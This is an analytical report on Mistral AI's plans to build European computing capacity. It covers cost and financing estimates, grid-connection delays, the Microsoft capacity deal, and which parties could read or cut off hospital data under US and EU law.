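The Swedish rate per megawatt covers both the building and the chips. EcoDataCenter's announcement lists "AI-specialized data centers, advanced compute capacity and localized AI capabilities", though the last item is vague. The two companies didn't say how they will split the cost, or whether the total includes rent and running costs for several years. If it does, the rate overstates the cost of building each megawatt of capacity.

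Most of the money probably goes on chips. The March loan comes to about €52,000 per GB300. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, a megawatt can power 500 to 700 of them. They would cost €26 million to €37 million, or 50% to 70% of the Swedish rate. The building is cheap by comparison. According to Data Center Map, Eclairion has received €160 million from the investment firm Tikehau Capital, less than a quarter of the loan for one batch of chips.

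A cost per megawatt based on one 23 MW site could easily be too high or too low for a gigawatt. Nvidia might discount a larger order, and a bigger site spreads the cost of the grid connection and cooling plant over more machines. But newer chips have tended to cost more per megawatt while doing more work, and land with a grid connection near Paris may cost far more than an old paper mill in Sweden. If the 23 MW is only the first stage of what the €1.2 billion pays for, the true cost per megawatt would be much lower.

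Neither estimate includes the cost of replacing chips. The chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel will be about four years old in 2030, and customers may want newer ones by then. If chips are 60% of the cost, replacing them across a full gigawatt would cost about €30 billion at today's prices. So reaching 1 GW would cost roughly €50 billion, and replacing chips to maintain that capacity would add billions every year.

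These figures also cast doubt on a smaller one that Mistral has used, €4 billion. VentureBeat describes Mistral Compute as a €4 billion investment with a roadmap to 200 MW and 1 GW. Spread over 200 MW, that is €20 million per megawatt, less than half of Mensch's estimate. At the Swedish rate, €4 billion would pay for 77 MW, the total of the three sites Mistral has announced. The match may be a coincidence, but it seems likely that the €4 billion covers the announced sites, or only Mistral's share of a larger bill, and not the whole 2027 target.

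### Where the money could come from

In September 2026 Mistral sold €3 billion of new shares at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest share sale ever completed by a European technology company. The South Korean chipmaker Samsung Electronics led the round, together with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. The state of Luxembourg also invested. Nvidia, ASML and Bpifrance, which already held shares, invested again.

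Even if Mistral spent all €3 billion on data centres, it would get only 57 MW at the Swedish rate. It won't spend it all that way, because the company listed research first among its plans for the money, followed by infrastructure, sales and expansion abroad. Selling shares can't pay for the gigawatt either, since the €50 billion cost is more than twice investors' valuation of the whole company.

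Mistral can build more if it uses the money from selling shares to support borrowing. If banks lent 70% of the cost of each new site and Mistral provided the rest, reaching 200 MW would take about €2.4 billion of its own money and €5.7 billion in loans. The money raised in September could just about cover Mistral's part, if the company didn't spend too much of it on research. Reaching 1 GW would take about €15 billion of its own money, equal to five more rounds like September's, and €35 billion in loans, or 48 times the loan of March 2026.

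At 6% interest, borrowing €35 billion would cost €2.1 billion a year, twice the revenue Mistral was aiming for in 2026. The company could afford that if it sold the capacity. At the revenue it expects in Sweden, about €17 million per megawatt each year, a fully sold gigawatt would bring in €17 billion a year. The risk is borrowing for machines that then sit half unused. Mistral can limit that risk by building in stages and borrowing for the next site only once it has filled the last.

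Public lenders may take some of the risk. In July, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public bank, was considering a loan of about €1 billion, which would be larger than the whole March loan. The bank lists Mistral AI SAS, the French company itself, as the promoter of the €3 billion project, so the money is meant for Mistral and not for EcoDataCenter or another landlord. But the bank calls the deal "project financing", so, as with the March loan, the legal borrower might be a separate company that Mistral sets up to own the chips.

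The bank had been appraising the project since 18 May. Its board must approve a loan before anyone signs it, and the bank describes the published amounts as indicative, so the €1 billion is not yet secured. The €3 billion project probably overlaps with spending already mentioned, because it covers France and Sweden, and the Borlänge site alone accounts for €1.2 billion. At the Swedish cost per megawatt, €3 billion would pay for another 57 MW at most.

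If the loan comes through and Mistral puts most of the September money into building, it will have perhaps €3 billion to €4 billion of the €8 billion it needs for 2027. The rest would have to come from other bank loans, advance payments from ECU customers and Microsoft's agreement to fund some Vera Rubin chips. Nebius, a newer Dutch cloud company that competes with Mistral, also expects to invest €8 billion, in a single site at Béthune in northern France, and raised another €250 million for it in October, according to Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*. The 2027 target is therefore expensive but within reach. It is much harder to see where the €42 billion for later years would come from, unless Mistral's sales grow very quickly or a partner such as MGX pays for a large part.

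### The queue for electricity

Even well-funded data centre operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, according to *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026). That is longer than it takes to get the permits and put up the building. An operator who joined the queue today might not get power until 2035.

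A shortage of grid capacity is only part of the reason. Loupia also cites the Institut Paris Region, the region's planning agency, on "phantom" projects. Developers can apply for a connection before they have a customer or even a firm intention to build, and their applications take up places in the queue of RTE, France's high-voltage grid operator. If RTE removed these projects, the real ones behind them would move up. RTE could do that much sooner than it could build new power lines, so the nine years may shorten.

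The queue helps explain why Mistral rents. Eclairion had power at Bruyères-le-Châtel before Mistral arrived, and Digital Realty and EcoDataCenter already had sites under way. By renting from them, Mistral got a place near the front of the queue that would have taken it years to reach alone. Renting works for 10 or 40 MW at a time, but few landlords have hundreds of spare megawatts, and those that do can also offer them to American cloud companies with far more money. Mistral has asked governments to reserve electricity for European AI companies, which would ease the problem if they agreed.

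Using sites in Sweden avoids the Paris queue, and the distance hardly matters for many customers. A request from Paris to central Sweden and back takes a few hundredths of a second, and training doesn't depend on distance at all. A French ministry that insists on keeping its computing in France would still need a site there.

### Chips and construction time

At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, 956 MW would power roughly 480,000 to 680,000 chips like those at Bruyères-le-Châtel, or 35 to 50 times the order Mistral financed in March. Lacroix said in May that computing was becoming "supply constrained", and gave this as a reason for Mistral to build its own capacity. But even with its own data centres, Mistral has to wait behind much larger buyers for chips. Nvidia has some reason to favour Mistral, as a shareholder and a partner at Fouju, but it depends far more on its American customers.

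Some of the manufacturing is moving to Europe. NVIDIA reports that the Taiwanese company Foxconn will make and test Vera Rubin systems in the Czech Republic, and that the French company Bull will assemble and check them in Angers. This could shorten delivery times to Mistral's sites, but it won't increase the supply of chips, which still come from Asia.

Mistral's sites take roughly one to three years, judging by its projects so far. Bruyères-le-Châtel went from announcement to production work in 12 months, with a building and power supply that were largely ready. At Borlänge, EcoDataCenter bought the land in September 2024, broke ground a year later and expects to open in 2027, about three years after the purchase. The partners announced Fouju in May 2025 and might start in 2028.

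On these timings, any capacity Mistral wants running by the end of 2027 has to come from a site that is already under construction or connected to power. The missing 123 MW is nearly three times what Mistral has at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Mistral would need to sign for it by early 2027 to leave time for the chips to arrive and for engineers to get them working. Mistral would then have to expand faster, adding about 267 MW a year to go from 200 MW at the end of 2027 to 1 GW at the end of 2030. That is the equivalent of a new Bruyères-le-Châtel every two months. If such sites take three years from the purchase of land, Mistral or its landlords need to have secured most of the land and power by the end of 2027, before ECU customers can see whether the first 200 MW arrived on time.

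## Microsoft as a customer for Mistral's capacity

When Microsoft and Mistral became partners in 2024, Microsoft announced that Mistral would develop and run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 21 July 2026 the two companies announced a deal in which Microsoft will spend billions of dollars to use Mistral's machines in Europe. The deal may well make Microsoft Mistral's largest customer. Three weeks later, Mistral presented its capacity plan as a way for Europe to control its own AI.

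### What the two companies agreed

Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced in a joint press release that Microsoft will use part of the capacity that Mistral is adding in Europe with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 (which reads documents), also became available in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Microsoft had already announced Mistral as a model provider there in May, in *Mistral joins Copilot Studio's growing lineup of model providers*. Customers can also run Mistral's models on Azure Local, Microsoft's system for servers on a customer's own premises, even without an outside connection.

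Only the first of these pays for new data centres. A bank in Canada or a factory with its own disconnected server can use Medium 3.5 through Foundry without relying on Mistral's machines.

Mistral and Microsoft will also sell together through Microsoft's enterprise sales teams, according to *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum. Microsoft will still offer OpenAI and Anthropic models to the same customers, and Patience points out that Mistral isn't Microsoft's default choice even for sovereign or regulated work.

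### Who pays and whose work runs there

Microsoft bought no new shares in Mistral, and the companies describe the deal as a purchase, although the word "fund" in the title of Dastin's Reuters report, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, could suggest an investment. Mistral gets the chips from Nvidia and space from a data centre company. Microsoft pays Mistral to use the machines, and Microsoft's customers pay Microsoft. If Microsoft pays partly in advance, Mistral could spend that money on chips, and "fund" would be accurate.

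The press release refers to "Mistral's expanded Europe-based GPU infrastructure", so Mistral probably owns and operates the machines, but BTW Media notes that the companies don't say who owns each system.

Microsoft plans to use the capacity for AI development, which could include training its own models, and for its cloud and AI services. Dastin reports that Azure customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. The Stack's *Microsoft taps Mistral for European GPU capacity and AI models* adds that Microsoft's European customers will be able to run OCR 4 there.

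Dastin calls this an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure for regulated industries, which is true of the machines but not of the whole service. A hospital that scans letters with OCR 4 through Foundry would have its contract and account with Microsoft, which is subject to US law, even if Mistral ran the model. Microsoft also hasn't promised to reserve the capacity for European customers.

### What is still unpublished

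*Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Microsoft declined to give the exact amount. Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics.

| Term | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Multibillion dollar" | The amount and the payment schedule |
| Length | Follows the production of Vera Rubin chips | Start and end dates, and the right to leave |
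| Size | "Thousands" of chips for Mistral's expansion | Megawatts, and Microsoft's share |
| Sites | Europe, with France named by Reuters | Which data centres |
| Delivery | Nothing | Dates and quantities |
| Idle machines | Nothing | Who pays for them |

Microsoft's deal with Nebius, the Dutch cloud company, is much easier to assess. It is worth $17.4 billion to Nebius and runs until 2031, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft signs multi-billion-dollar AI pact with Nebius*. But Nebius is publicly traded and Mistral is not, so Mistral has less duty to disclose its contracts.

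For a lender, the most important missing term is who pays for idle machines. If Microsoft reserves €100 million of computing capacity a year and uses 60% of it, Mistral receives €100 million under a contract that charges for the reservation, but €60 million under one that charges for use. A cautious bank would lend against the first contract but give the second little weight.

Microsoft described its commitment as following Vera Rubin's production rather than as a fixed multi-year contract, Patience reports. The anchor customers for European Compute Units, by contrast, can't leave early. The billions Microsoft has committed may therefore be worth less as security than the headline suggests, unless the contract sets a minimum payment for each batch of chips.

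Microsoft's commitment seems more likely to be at the lower end of "multibillion", which should mean at least $2 billion, or about €1.7 billion. Mistral expects revenue of €87 million per megawatt (MW) over five years from its Swedish site. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for about 20 MW. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, describes a planned British site with 23,040 Nvidia GPUs in 50 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts each. At the same power per chip, 20 MW would power about 9,000 chips, which fits "thousands". A $5 billion commitment would pay for 50 MW and some 23,000 chips, too many to fit that description. Vera Rubin chips may need more power and Microsoft may pay a different price, so this is a rough estimate.

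Even $2 billion would be more than the value of all Mistral's contracts in September 2025, which totaled €1.4 billion. But 20 MW is only a tenth of the capacity Mistral wants by the end of 2027.

It would also nearly fill the 23 MW site at Borlänge in Sweden, where Mistral has said it will install Vera Rubin chips. But Reuters mentions France, where one candidate is the Fouju campus, which is further along than it seemed in August. Mistral has secured 96 MW there and could expand to 200 MW, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). With the 77 MW at its three other sites, that would give Mistral 173 MW. But Fouju is due to open in early 2028, just after Mistral's deadline for 200 MW, and the court challenges could delay it further.

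### Why Nvidia's count is larger

On the day of the announcement, NVIDIA wrote that "tens of thousands of GPUs" would power the next generation of Mistral Compute and Microsoft's European AI infrastructure. In the same post, it described Mistral's expansion as involving "thousands" of GPUs. The larger number probably includes chips that Microsoft will use in Europe without Mistral.

The British company Nscale (2026), working closely with Microsoft, plans to bring more than 100,000 GPUs to Europe, starting in 2027. Mujtaba, in *130,000 Rubin GPUs Are Being Deployed at Nscale For Microsoft*, puts the total for Microsoft at 130,000 after a later order. Nvidia's "tens of thousands" therefore can't include everything Microsoft has ordered, and Nvidia doesn't explain what it does include. The joint release's "thousands" is the safer figure for Mistral's part, because using Nvidia's could overstate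 the deal tenfold.

### Extra capacity, or less to go round?

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the deal "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing" of Mistral Compute, according to New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026). This is plausible because Microsoft is a very safe debtor, which matters to banks. La Clé Publique argues that European industrial projects often lack a big customer like this, who signs before the capacity exists. The newspaper also argues that Europe can be sovereign without making every transistor, as long as it keeps enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice.

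The objection to Microsoft as a customer is that it already has more computing power than any European company, and no one else can use a GPU while Microsoft is using it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that the deal revives old questions about sovereignty. BTW Media adds that Mistral's expansion now depends more heavily on an American buyer as well as an American chip supplier.

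Which side is right depends largely on whether Mistral's building is limited by financing or by the supply of power and chips. Suppose Mistral could finance 10 MW by itself and 40 MW with Microsoft's commitment, and Microsoft takes 20 MW. European customers then get 20 MW instead of 10. If Mistral could have financed the 40 MW anyway but can't get power or chips for more, Microsoft's share leaves European customers with 20 MW instead of 40.

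Until the end of 2027, powered sites and chips seem to limit Mistral's capacity more than funding does, so Microsoft is more likely to displace other customers during that period. After that, Mistral needs roughly €42 billion to grow from 200 MW to 1 gigawatt, and a customer like Microsoft could significantly increase how much gets built. Europe would therefore benefit more from the deal if Microsoft received its share late, though Microsoft presumably wants it early.

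Some of the displaced customers may also return to Mistral's capacity through Microsoft. If a French insurer rents the machines through Azure, they still run European work, but the insurer is dealing with an American company instead of directly with Mistral.

### A hypothetical site with one big tenant

The following numbers are invented, apart from prices that roughly match Mistral's Swedish project. They are not an estimate of the Microsoft deal.

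A 20 MW site costs €1 billion. Mistral borrows €700 million at 6% and repays it over five years, which costs €166 million a year. Rent, staff and electricity add €60 million, bringing the annual total to €226 million. Each megawatt earns €17 million a year when rented, so the site breaks even when customers rent about two-thirds of it.

| Big tenant's share | Its yearly payment | Costs it covers | Left for others | Result if it leaves and others fill the rest |
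|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €68 million | 30% | 16 MW | €46 million surplus |
| 50% | €170 million | 75% | 10 MW | €56 million shortfall |
| 80% | €272 million | 120% | 4 MW | €158 million shortfall |

A bank would most like a tenant that takes 80% of the capacity, because its payments cover all the costs before anyone else signs. But that tenant leaves the least room for European customers, and losing it would do the most damage. With a tenant that takes 20%, Mistral has to find many more customers before the bank will lend, but the site can survive losing any one of them.

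The big tenant can also bargain. If the 80% tenant got a 20% discount, its payments would fall to €218 million, slightly too little to cover the costs. It could ask for another discount when the contract came up for renewal, and Mistral would find it hard to refuse.

Leasing half the site to one tenant is a reasonable compromise if the other half goes to customers with long contracts of their own. Those customers could come from Mistral's anchor group. But Microsoft has a stronger position than an ordinary tenant because it also sells Mistral's models. In a serious dispute, Mistral could lose both its biggest tenant and one of its best sales channels.

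### What happened at Loughton

Nscale has already lost Microsoft as the anchor tenant of a data centre at Loughton, in Essex, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Nscale announced the site in September 2025 as part of a contract with Microsoft reportedly worth $24 billion. The site was to have 23,040 GPUs installed by early 2027. Grid officials then told Nscale that they couldn't supply enough power until the 2030s, Wheatley reports, and Microsoft ended the agreement. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

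The timing was bad for Nscale, which had confidentially filed to go public a month earlier. It says its relationship with Microsoft remains strong and that it is looking for other power sources for Loughton. Its other projects for Microsoft, in Texas, Portugal and Norway, are apparently still on track.

Microsoft left a site that had no power, which suggests that its commitments depend on delivery, not that it would abandon a working site. Mistral's next large campus, at Fouju, is also waiting for grid power, and the grid operator RTE is due to provide the first 240 MW by the end of 2027. If RTE is late and Microsoft's machines are meant to go there, Mistral's lenders will want to know whether Microsoft can withdraw.

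### An installation with no outside connection

The part of the deal that gives customers the most control doesn't use Mistral's data centres. A hospital could install Azure Local on its own servers, load Medium 3.5 and cut the outside connection. As with any model on the hospital's own servers, a doctor's letter processed by the model would stay inside the hospital, Microsoft and Mistral would have no record of the request, and nobody outside could change the model or switch it off.

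On Mistral AI's EU endpoint, by contrast, the hospital mainly chooses the region, while Mistral runs the model and decides when to retire it.

With the basement servers, the hospital also has to do work it would avoid by using the endpoint. It has to buy GPUs, find people who can run them, and estimate how many letters it will need to process on its busiest day, because it can't borrow extra machines. Someone has to carry in security updates, and known flaws remain unpatched until they do. BTW Media advises customers to find out how updates work in disconnected settings before relying on them.

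Azure Local has a middle setting that keeps the customer's servers connected to Azure for some services. This makes updates easier, but the hospital would need to ask what information leaves the building and what stops working if the connection fails.

Even the disconnected hospital depends on Microsoft for software and support. If it uses Medium 3.5, it could switch to other software because the model's weights are open. Patience therefore sees the offer more as a supported way to run a model that companies could already host themselves, and less as a new freedom. OCR 4 is proprietary, so its users would need Mistral's permission to move it. Patience says both models can run disconnected, but Reuters mentions only Mistral's open models, so a customer who wants to run OCR 4 offline would need to check that this is possible.

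Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Azure Local and Mistral's capacity together would provide "continuous and assured access". The promise was especially relevant in July, a month after the US government paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It is convincing for a disconnected server, but less so for a customer who reaches Mistral's machines through Azure and therefore also needs Microsoft's service to stay up.

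### Since July

By late November, neither Mistral nor Microsoft had announced that Mistral's Vera Rubin chips had arrived or that Microsoft had begun using Mistral's capacity. In July, Nvidia named five companies with Vera Rubin racks already running, including Microsoft and Nebius but not Mistral. Nscale has since switched on its first, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

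Borlänge was never due to open before 2027, so Mistral isn't necessarily late. But Microsoft can manage without the site in the meantime. On 19 November, Microsoft and Nvidia announced wider access to Vera Rubin machines in Azure's own data centres (Salvator, 2026, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*). Microsoft's cloud customers can therefore use these chips before Mistral opens the first site announced for them.

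## Who could read the data or stop the service

A hospital that wants a model to summarise its doctors' letters can run an open-weight model on its own machines or send the letters to Mistral's EU endpoint. It can also use a Mistral model on an American company's cloud, or buy an American company's European service, such as OpenAI's European data residency or the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs separately from its other data centres.

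| Way of running the model | Who can read the letters | Whom a court could order to disclose them | Who can cut off the service | Who must supply replacement chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the hospital's own machines | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital | Usually Nvidia, through a server maker |
| Mistral's EU endpoint | Mistral, and any supplier that handles the text | Mistral and those suppliers | Mistral, or a supplier it relies on | Nvidia |
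| A Mistral model on an American cloud | The cloud company, unless its design prevents this | The cloud company | The cloud company or Mistral | Nvidia, or the cloud company if it designs its own |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS staff in the EU, for services that allow staff access | AWS's European companies, and possibly Amazon in the US | AWS | Nvidia or Amazon |
| OpenAI's European data residency | OpenAI staff, in limited cases | OpenAI Ireland, and possibly OpenAI in the US | OpenAI | Nvidia and other American chip companies |

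The table shows what each party could do, not how likely each is to do it. A government with authority over any of these companies could also order that company to stop serving a customer.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

American investigators in a drugs case served Microsoft with a warrant for data it stored in Ireland. In July 2016 an appeals court ruled that US law did not let them demand data held abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act).

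*Title 18* of the U.S. Code obliges a provider to disclose customers' data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. This applies to companies that offer communication services, or computer storage and processing, to the public. The second category probably includes a company that runs AI models for paying customers, but probably not a hospital that runs a model for its own staff.

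The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents this as a clarification of existing law. It names France among the countries that claim the same power over data stored abroad, so a French judge could presumably demand text that Mistral keeps in its US region.

Suppose American prosecutors suspect a drug company of bribing French doctors and want a letter that a hospital sent to a cloud provider. Under Justice Department guidance, they should ask the hospital first if that is practical and wouldn't compromise the investigation. To get the text from the provider, they have to convince a judge that there is probable cause to believe a specific crime occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The provider may tell the hospital about the warrant unless a judge forbids it, and such orders generally last no more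 than a year. If the provider objects that European law prohibits the disclosure, the court weighs the interests of both countries, so the European law helps the provider's case but doesn't decide it.

This is the account of the department that uses the power, and it covers criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies work under other laws.

### When a French company falls under US jurisdiction

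American courts can have jurisdiction over Mistral even though it is a French company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a court looks at how far a foreign company has deliberately directed its business into the United States. In civil cases about websites, courts have considered how interactive the site was, whether the company promoted it to local customers, and how many of them used it.

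Mistral sells a US endpoint, so it has clearly directed some business to the US. AWS, which benefits from making the point, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States.

An American court would therefore probably find it had jurisdiction over Mistral in at least some cases. Jurisdiction would be harder to establish in a case about a French hospital's letter processed on the EU endpoint, because the letter has nothing to do with Mistral's American business. But once a court has jurisdiction, the test is whether the company controls the data, and Mistral runs both endpoints. Mistral could strengthen its position by moving the US service into a separate company with no access to its European systems. A European host with no American parent, customers or suppliers would be safer still.

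Prosecutors could also serve the warrant on one of Mistral's American suppliers. An unofficial directory suggested in May that Google provides some of the machines behind Mistral's API. If it does, a warrant served on Google would require it to hand over only what it possessed or controlled.

The March 2026 version of Mistral AI's data agreement contains little about such orders. Mistral may process personal data without the customer's instructions if the law requires it, but must then tell the customer unless the law forbids doing so. The agreement does not commit Mistral to contesting an order.

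### What EU law says about such orders

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a non-EU court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, covers this rule.

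Under such a treaty, American prosecutors would ask the French authorities for the letter, who would review the request under French law. This protects the hospital better, but the U.S. Department of Justice complains that it can take many months. The CLOUD Act allows a faster process in which two countries agree to let each one's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. As of January 2026, the United States had such agreements with Britain and Australia but not with the EU, according to the blog post *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026).

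Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order doesn't by itself give a company a legal basis for handing over data, but the company may find another basis elsewhere in the regulation, according to the law firm Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*. If it can't, it can ask the American court to narrow the order. If that fails, it has to break either US law or the GDPR.

The EDPB's guidelines focus on orders that foreign authorities send directly to companies in the EU. They exclude the situation that matters most for American clouds, in which a foreign authority orders a parent company in its own country to produce data and the parent asks its EU subsidiary for it. The GDPR still binds the subsidiary.

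### What AWS promises

AWS designed its European Sovereign Cloud for customers with these worries. It set up four German companies to own and run the first region, which is in Germany. Their managing directors are EU citizens who live in the EU. At least two of the advisory board's five members must have no affiliation with Amazon. Customers in the EU sign their contract with a different Amazon company, in Luxembourg.

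Under the contract terms that AWS (2025) published, only staff based in the EU operate the service, and staff elsewhere have no technical means of reading customers' content. If a government demands that content, AWS will try to redirect the demand to the customer and will challenge it if it conflicts with EU law. If AWS still has to comply, it will disclose only the minimum. These commitments are stronger than those in Mistral's data agreement.

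But AWS may also move content out of the EU when necessary to obey a "valid and binding order of a governmental body". The exception isn't limited to European governments.

Amazon also owns the whole structure. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in The Register's *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud* that the German companies provide some legal insulation, but American ownership is an important limit on it. An American court would have to decide on the facts whether Amazon controls the data its subsidiary holds. AWS could point to the technical barriers and the European directors. Prosecutors could reply that an owner can normally replace directors who refuse to cooperate.

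The technical barriers may protect the hospital better than the legal ones. Encryption with a key that only the hospital holds protects a stored letter, but a model needs readable text to write a summary. AWS's server rental service, EC2, uses hardware designed so that AWS staff can't see what a customer is processing. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no mechanism for staff to get in. If the hospital ran an open model on an EC2 server, AWS might have nothing readable to hand over.

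This works only if AWS offers a server in that region with enough GPU memory for the model. AWS's ready-made AI services may have different protections, so the hospital would need to check whether AWS staff can access data in the service it wants to use.

AWS also promises 12 months' notice before it closes the region, and says the service can run indefinitely without a connection to infrastructure outside the EU. If the law forces it to close sooner, it promises only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. An American order to stop serving a customer could therefore test how independent the German companies are.

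### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's service is closer to Mistral's, since the hospital sends its letters to a model that the developer runs. According to OpenAI, eligible API customers can have their content stored and processed in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI charges 10% extra for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026, the same surcharge as Mistral's. Account data, billing records and usage statistics may leave the region, as they may with Mistral. OpenAI offers batch processing in Europe, which Mistral's EU endpoint lacks.

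OpenAI's retention rules for its European region are stricter in some ways than Mistral's 30-day default. Customers in that region must adopt one of several special retention settings, and the two strictest keep their text out of the logs OpenAI uses to detect abuse. These settings also limit what a court can obtain with a warrant, because OpenAI can't hand over text it has already deleted.

OpenAI's strictest data settings have exceptions. With written notice, OpenAI can stop a particular customer from using them with a given model, and in some cases its staff may then read text that its software flags as possibly breaking its rules. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse and has someone review them. A children's hospital that sends medical photographs would want to ask about images flagged by mistake.

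The protection is weaker in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own application. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises eligible enterprise and education customers that GPU work on their content will stay in the region. Other processing, including extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may happen elsewhere. If a doctor uploads a letter as a PDF, a computer outside Europe could therefore process its full text before the model in Europe receives it.

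A small clinic might buy ChatGPT Business instead. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, OpenAI is gradually letting these customers choose where it stores their content, but not where the model runs. Abuse-monitoring data stays in the United States.

European customers contract with OpenAI Ireland. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), authorities outside Ireland normally have to go through Irish legal process, but OpenAI Ireland may in some cases answer a foreign order directly if that is consistent with Irish and EU law. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law prohibits it or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. As with AWS, American prosecutors could instead serve the parent company and argue that it controls the data.

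### A Mistral model on an American cloud

If the hospital uses a Mistral model through Microsoft's Foundry, Microsoft handles the letters and would receive any warrant for them. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), Mistral sees a customer's data only if the customer includes it in a support request that the cloud company passes on. Microsoft agreed in July to use Mistral's machines, which could complicate this because some Foundry requests might run on hardware that Mistral operates.

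Either Mistral or the cloud company can end the service. Mistral may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't pay. It may also do so when the law requires it or when continued use could cause harm. The hospital's rights also end automatically if Mistral and the cloud company end their agreement. Mistral gives at least six months' notice before it discontinues a product, but the terms include no notice period if that agreement ends.

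The same terms apply if the hospital gets a Mistral product from a cloud company or reseller and installs it on its own machines. When the agreement ends, the hospital has seven days to destroy every copy, including versions it has customised, and certify that it has done so. Mistral couldn't switch off a disconnected server, but the hospital would break its contract if it kept using the model.

The first row of the table is therefore accurate only for weights that the hospital can keep under an open licence, such as those of Mistral Large 3 or GLM-5.2. With a proprietary model such as OCR 4, the hospital would control who reads its documents, but Mistral could still end the hospital's right to process them with that model.

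### How often governments have used these powers

According to The Register, a Microsoft executive admitted under oath to a French Senate inquiry in 2025 that the company couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never reach the American government. That shows the legal power exists, but there is much less evidence that it has been used against European organisations.

AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, the CLOUD Act has not led it to give the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. This is AWS's own count, but it covers the kind of data the hospital would store.

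OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reported 75 such requests in the previous six months and said it disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Most of the requests may concern people who use ChatGPT at home, and the 2026 figures are not broken down by country. The figures show that investigators increasingly want AI conversations as evidence, but not whether investigators have obtained any from a European business.

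American authorities are therefore unlikely to use a warrant to obtain an ordinary hospital's letters. Criminals who break into a badly maintained server are probably a bigger danger, so a hospital with few security staff might reasonably prefer a professional host. A defence ministry, or a company that American prosecutors are already investigating, has more reason to worry about a warrant.

The US government set a more worrying precedent for cutting off a service in June 2026, when it paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A pause like that can affect every foreign customer at once, whereas a warrant has to identify the account it covers. The CLOUD Act covers only disclosure, so an order to stop a service has to rest on other laws, such as sanctions or export controls.

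If an American supplier had to withdraw, Mistral would have an advantage because it could keep running its own models on machines it controls in France. Part of its service might still fail.

### Chips that work and chips that haven't arrived

Mistral's machines contain American chips, and the United States could refuse to export more of them. The chips already at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working, but Mistral would slowly lose capacity as they failed, and might also lose access to Nvidia's software updates and technical support.

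If 5% of the chips failed each year and Mistral couldn't replace them, it would still have about 81% of them after four years. Its customers would have time to adapt, though by then companies elsewhere would be using much better chips.

A US refusal to grant export licences for chips would do far more damage to Mistral's plans. Mistral hopes to have up to 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2030. Bruyères-le-Châtel accounts for 44 megawatts of that, so Mistral still has to get the chips for more than 95% of it. European Compute Units promise customers access to this future capacity, but a contract between European companies can't oblige the US government to grant a licence.

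The United States has considered limiting chip exports to parts of the EU before. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners, including France and Sweden, buy advanced chips almost freely, while other EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, would have faced limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. Mistral's present sites are in countries that could have bought chips almost freely, but the limits might have affected a plan to build across Europe.

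The November 2026 US rule on chips that serve Chinese companies can also affect European data centres. If Mistral rented a large share of a site to a Chinese customer, it could have more trouble getting chips for that site. The US government therefore has some influence over whom Mistral serves, even at a data centre in France.

A complete halt to chip exports to France still seems unlikely. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and wants to sell it chips. The American chip industry also depends on machines from ASML, another of Mistral's shareholders. A chip shortage is more plausible and could delay Mistral's plans even if the US government did nothing.

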